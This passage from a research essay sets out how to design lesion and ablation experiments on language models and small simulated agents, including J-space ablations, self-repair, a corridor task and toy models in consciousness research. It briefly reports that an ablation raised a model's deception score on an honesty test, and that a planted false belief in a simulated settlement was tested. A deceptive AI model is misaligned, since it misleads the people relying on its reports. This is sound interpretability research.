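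On a second honesty test, the ablation raised the trained model's deception score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained control model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the damage was general. Someone who looked only at the trained model would have attributed the whole increase of 0.18 to the loss of what training had added.

Researchers need to test other tasks after ablating a component, because a negative control doesn't show that the component is specific to the task that led them to it. The J-space ablation that produced the stream-of-consciousness result also removed the feeling from the model's descriptions of other people, such as someone waiting by the phone for bad news. These descriptions stayed detailed but read more like logs of events. The ablation evidently affects language about experience in general, not just the model's reports about itself.

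Part of that loss also follows from the definition. Before the ablation, "thinking" was among the ten strongest words in 58% of the readouts taken while the model described itself, and "feeling" was in 17%. A method that removes the strongest words often removes these, and a description without them tends to sound less like an account of experience.

### When other parts take over

A language model may recover from an ablation because later layers make up for some of the lost computation, which researchers call self-repair. The J-space experiments show one way this could happen. Swapping the part of a representation outside the J-space changed the model's answer on 28% of prompts. When the researchers held the relevant J-space strengths at their normal values, the figure fell to 6%. Later layers had apparently used the swapped part to write the new concept into the J-space.

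The same process could undo an ablation. If a researcher removes "spider" from the J-space at one layer, most of the model's representation of the spider is still there, and the next layer may write the word back. Removing vectors across a band of layers makes this harder. If an ablation at a single layer had no effect, that would be weak evidence that the model wasn't using the J-space.

A made-up example shows how much difference self-repair makes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the intact model uses a component. If the model doesn't use it, ablating the component still causes a decline 5% of the time, through general damage. If the model does use it, ablation always causes a decline unless another component takes over.

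| | Chance the model used the component, after a decline | After no decline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else can take over | 95% | 0% |
| Another component takes over half the time | 91% | 34% |

Self-repair makes a decline slightly weaker evidence that the model used the component. It makes a null result much weaker evidence that the model didn't use it, because the chance that it did is still about one in three after a null result.

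However, a decline is now informative. Something else might have taken over the removed component's role, and the decline shows that it didn't, or at least not completely. If the component were known to be the only route, removing it would have to cause a decline, and the researcher would learn nothing from seeing one.

He and Wu found an example of each result. In one set of models, the answering module could read all the facts and work out the answer alone. Switching the workspace off still reduced accuracy by 75 percentage points, so the models had come to depend on a workspace that their wiring did not require them to use. In the models with a second route, described earlier, switching the workspace off made the models get only a few more answers wrong, and He and Wu needed the test with replaced messages to show that the models used it.

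Null results are harder to interpret in a large model. Gurnee and colleagues used the same swaps across sixteen kinds of question, such as a country's capital or its language. The swaps produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when their strength was doubled. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside a workspace in a form that doesn't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

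While another model, Opus 4.5, worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, so at least some numbers appear in the readouts during a calculation. He and Wu could list every route between the modules of their main models and check which ones carried the information. Nobody can yet do that for Claude, so the failed swaps still fit either explanation.

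## How can a lesion test be designed so that it could fail?

Unlike Claude's developers, the builder of a small agent can decide before an experiment which results the wiring will allow. A better version of Sanyal's experiment would use that control to make sure the wiring doesn't determine the important results in advance.

### Give the component a chance to matter

An experiment can accidentally rule out a component's contribution. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) describes a simulated mining settlement where saboteurs cut a mine's supports at night and a tribunal later decides who was to blame. The tribunal can use tool marks and the inhabitants' beliefs. When the researchers hid all the beliefs, correct verdicts rose from 70 to 75 out of 102, so the beliefs seemed to make the tribunal less accurate.

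But the saboteurs always struck unseen, so no belief about a crime could come from witnessing it. The researchers wrote down a new test in advance, then gave one miner a true first-hand belief about each crime when a suitable miner was available. Access to beliefs now helped the tribunal name more saboteurs in 9 of 11 seeds.

Similarly, the lingering signal in plain Ipsundrum could not change the agent's plans. A fair test needs a task where a lingering signal would help, and an action rule that can use the signal but doesn't have to.

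### A task with more than one solution

Suppose the agent walks down a corridor two lanes wide and, after ten steps, has to enter the left or right arm of a junction. One arm contains a hazard. On half the trials, a harmful smell at the start means the hazard is on the left. On the other half, there is no smell and the hazard is on the right. An agent that remembers nothing will choose the safe arm half the time.

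The marker is the arm the agent enters. The environment records this without reading the sensor, so if cutting the loop changes the marker, that change does not follow from how the marker is defined.

The agent scores each action $a$ by

$$\text{score}(a) = c_a + u_a N^s_t + v_a p_t$$

where $N^s_t$ is the sensor's signal and $p_t$ is the lane the agent is in. Each action has its own weights $c_a$, $u_a$ and $v_a$, which the agent learns from a reward for entering the safe arm. Because $u_a$ can differ between left and right, a lingering signal no longer cancels out when the agent compares them.

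The agent can now solve the task in at least two ways. It can wait until the junction and check whether the signal is still raised. Or it can step into the other lane as soon as it smells the hazard, and later choose an arm according to its lane. The second method stores the memory in the agent's position and doesn't need the loop.

### Work out the built-in results first

In Sanyal's agent, the feedback loop mostly amplified a constant bias, so the new loop should return only the integrator's distance from its resting value. The resting signal is then 0.5 with or without feedback. The loop's gain also has to rise, because at about 0.2 most of a brief stimulus disappears after one step.

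With a gain $k$ of 0.8 and an integrator constant $d$ of 0.5, the loop carries $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$ of the signal from one step to the next. If the smell raises the sensor by 0.4, the loop adds 0.16 on the next step, then 0.144, and a tenth less each step after that. The trace adds up to 1.6, and after ten steps about 0.06 remains.

The test needs some noise, because without it the agent could read even the smallest trace. If the noise entering the sensor has a standard deviation of 0.02, it also circulates in the loop and gives the signal a standard deviation of about 0.027. The best cut-off at the junction would then identify the smell on about 87% of trials.

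The researcher can therefore publish several predictions before the run. Cutting the loop just after the smell should remove the whole trace of 1.6. An agent that relies only on the signal at the junction should score at most 87%, and the lesion should reduce its score to 50%. Confirming these predictions would show that the program works, but it would not be a discovery.

The findings are the results that depart from these predictions. An agent that scores 99% must be using another route, and an agent that never gets above 50% has failed to learn a solution that exists. Marsden and colleagues show that such predictions can fail. They expected that as evidence got worse, the tribunal would become less decisive before it became less accurate. Instead, damaging one source of evidence made the tribunal less accurate but no less decisive, and removing another made it slightly more accurate.

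### Cross the loop with affect

Sanyal never tested affect without the loop. The new design includes all four combinations of affect and the loop, and every variant uses the same sensor, the same rule for repeating the perception script, and the same treatment of pleasant input. The variants with affect learn weights for valence and arousal instead of using the caution penalty that Sanyal set by hand.

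An agent with affect but without the sensory loop still has recurrence, because its body budget carries its value forward from step to step. The budget may recover slowly after a harmful smell, so it could also hold a trace of that smell. The experiment can therefore test the sensory loop, but not recurrence in general.

Each row of the following table is a hypothetical set of results, showing the percentage of trials on which the agents choose the safe arm.

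| Neither | Loop only | Affect only | Both | What the researcher could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87 | 50 | 87 | The agents use the loop to remember the smell, and affect adds nothing |
| 50 | 50 | 87 | 87 | Affect provides the memory, and the agents don't learn to use the loop |
| 50 | 87 | 87 | 87 | Either component can provide the memory |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 87 | Affect and the loop together make the task learnable |
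| 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | The agents have another solution, probably the lanes |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | The agents did not learn the task, so it cannot show what the loop contributes |

A standard way to compare the four scores is the interaction, which measures how much the loop's effect depends on affect:

$$(\text{both} - \text{affect only}) - (\text{loop only} - \text{neither})$$

In the third row this is $(87-87)-(87-50) = -37$. The negative number here means that one component can substitute for the other, though it could be misread as a sign that they interfere with each other.

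The variants also help researchers interpret lesions made after training. Suppose the agents with only a loop fall from 87% to 50% when the researcher cuts the loop, while agents that never had a loop learn to score 99% by changing lanes. Then the first group has come to depend on the loop even though the task does not require one.

### Replace the loop with a list

A lesion removes both the loop and the persistence it produces. To separate them, a researcher can replace the loop with a different kind of memory that fades at the same rate. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, show that a fading memory can take two equivalent forms:

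$$z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,y_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{j \geq 0} \lambda^j y_{t-j}$$

Here $y_t$ is the observation at step $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how slowly the memory $z_t$ fades. The first form is a loop that mixes each new observation into the old memory. The second keeps a list of past observations and adds them up, giving older ones less weight.

The same algebra works for the redesigned sensor:

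$$N^s_t = b + I_t + k(1-d)\sum_{j \geq 0}\alpha^j I_{t-1-j}$$

where $b$ is the resting level, $I_t$ is the sensory input including its noise, and $\alpha$ is the carry-over of 0.9. A smell of 0.4 adds $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ on the next step and 0.144 on the one after, exactly as the loop did. A list of the last 66 inputs would hold 99.9% of the total weight.

When the list gives the agent the same numbers as the loop, the agent has to behave in the same way after the swap. The behaviour's survival is then another built-in result, useful mainly for checking the code. It can't show whether the behaviour depends on persistence or on something more that the loop contributes.

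The test could go either way only if the two memories can behave differently. Sanyal's affect layer can strengthen the loop, so the signal fades more slowly when the agent is aroused. In a list with fixed weights, the signal always fades at the same rate. If an agent with affect stays cautious for just as long with the list, the changing rate doesn't matter. If its caution ends sooner, the next step is to try a list whose weights change with arousal. Only a difference that remains after that would suggest that the loop itself contributes something.

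A hazard strong enough to push the sensor to its ceiling would also separate the two, but for the less interesting reason that the loop would store the capped signal and the list the full input.

The researcher should add up the list of recent observations before giving it to the agent. Eberhard and colleagues trained agents on a similar maze, giving some a fading trace and others a full list of recent observations. The agents with the trace did better in long corridors, because the networks that took the full list as input became very large and hard to train. An agent that fails with a raw list may therefore have failed because the list made learning harder, even if it did not need a loop.

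Phua included a similar control for the self-model's robustness to noise. The control replaces the self-model with simpler ways of compressing the workspace, including a fixed random one, to test whether any bottleneck would have the same benefit.

### The costs in seeds and inspection

A fourth variant is easy to build, but comparing it precisely with the others takes many runs. Sanyal's interval for scanning implies a standard deviation of about 14 events across seeds. If the variant with only affect varied as much, 20 seeds per variant would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 12 or 13 scan events, about 40% of the original effect. Detecting a difference of 5 would take about 125 seeds per variant. Using the same seeds for all four variants may reduce that number.

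These runs are quick for agents with fixed weights. When the agents learn, each variant needs a separate training run for every seed, so 50 seeds and four variants mean 200 trained agents. The researcher can reuse each agent for the lesion, the sham and the list.

Some of those agents will fail to learn. Phua excluded any agent that matched fewer than 95% of the actions of the program it was copying, which limits the conclusions to agents that learned. In the corridor task, failure to learn is one of the outcomes being studied, so the researcher should report how many agents failed in each variant.

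Learning also makes an agent harder to inspect. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) warns that if a workspace is removed from an AI model, self-repair could let it move elsewhere unnoticed. The corridor agent has so few learned weights that a reader can print them all and see whether it uses the signal or the lane. A larger network might find solutions that nobody anticipated, but identifying them would take much more work.

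### Match the claim to what the researcher removed

A lesion result can support claims of different strengths, and the wording should make clear which one the researcher is making.

| Claim | Example wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The code works as intended | "Cutting the loop removed the predicted trace of 1.6." | A measured effect that matches the calculation |
| The behaviour depends on the component in this agent | "These trained agents chose the safe arm less often without their sensory loop." | A lesion and a sham, on a task the agent could have solved another way |
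| The dependence holds across implementations | "Agents with four kinds of memory all needed a lasting trace of the smell." | Independently written agents with different memories and training methods |

More seeds make the second claim more precise but cannot turn it into the third, because every seed runs the same design.

In one experiment, Marsden and colleagues removed the gate that decides which observations an inhabitant stores as lasting beliefs. The number of stored beliefs rose from about 800 to 44,000, and the number of actions the settlement accepted in a week fell from about 17 to 6. Removing the gate disabled several mechanisms at once, including a novelty filter and a limit on intake, so they attribute the drop in accepted actions to the combined loss and make no claim about any one part.

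Sanyal's affect layer is also a bundle, so he could likewise claim that, in an agent with a loop, scanning and caution appeared only when he added the whole layer.

Marsden and colleagues also answer a version of the circularity objection. They programmed their settlement to refuse invalid actions, so a critic could call its success a tautology. They reply that engineers design databases to stay consistent, and it is still worth testing whether the databases do so under load. They call a property "load-tested" only if something happened that could have broken it. Refusal was load-tested because inhabitants attempted 5,455 actions based on a planted false belief, and the settlement refused them all. The rule against accepting false claims only "held", because a panel of language models made 2,581 claims to have finished a duty and none were false.

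This distinction would also improve reports of null results. Plain Ipsundrum showed no caution, but it was never tested on a task that required it to use its signal, as the corridor task would.

They have not released the software, so outsiders cannot rerun the experiments. They also never changed the inhabitants' minds and the institution's rules in the same experiment. They acknowledge this and plan to prioritize a crossed design in future work.

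### What could a toy system teach about consciousness?

Even if this experiment worked perfectly, it would explain only how a few small agents remember a smell. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, argues that deliberately simplified systems can still help. Researchers in her field, integrated information theory (IIT), use networks of three to six units to work out what the theory predicts. They are now testing one of these predictions, that neurons can contribute to experience even while silent.

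Albantakis also thinks a toy model forces a theory's supporters to specify what they think is sufficient for consciousness. A handful of neurons can arguably meet the functional criteria of global workspace theory, so its supporters must either accept that such a small network is conscious or add another requirement. She considers it unscientific to add one, such as a minimum size, merely to avoid an uncomfortable conclusion.

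The corridor agent raises a similar question. A loop with a gain of 0.8 holds a trace for many steps, but the trace still fades. Anyone who accepts Humphrey's theory would have to say whether that is enough for an ipsundrum and, if not, how much stronger the loop would need to be.

Albantakis also presents two arguments against toy models. Consciousness may require complexity that they leave out by design. Nobody can check whether a toy model is conscious, because in her view researchers can validate a theory only in people who can report their experiences.

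Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac draw almost the opposite lesson from a successful model. Michel's *Computational Modeling and Consciousness* describes their idea of "refutation by implementation", which holds that if someone can program a theory's core principles, that is evidence that the theory is incomplete. On this view, a working ipsundrum would count against Humphrey's theory. But the argument seems to assume that the program isn't conscious, which someone who accepts the theory could deny.

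An article in The Transmitter makes a more modest case for models of two or three neurons, arguing in part that researchers can use them to benchmark their methods. The corridor agent would be useful for this even to someone with no interest in Humphrey. Its builder could make a version with two memories and test whether a standard lesion study detects both.

The replacement test shows the limits of behavioural evidence most clearly. According to Albantakis, IIT allows two systems to behave identically while only one is conscious, so an agent that behaves the same with a list might still have lost something that matters. She adds that a computer's causal structure does not usually resemble that of the system it simulates. On that view, the loop in Sanyal's program may be the wrong kind of loop, because what matters is how the chip's physical parts affect one another. A supporter of IIT would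 want the feedback built in hardware, and even then the agent's choice of arm would not reveal whether it was conscious.
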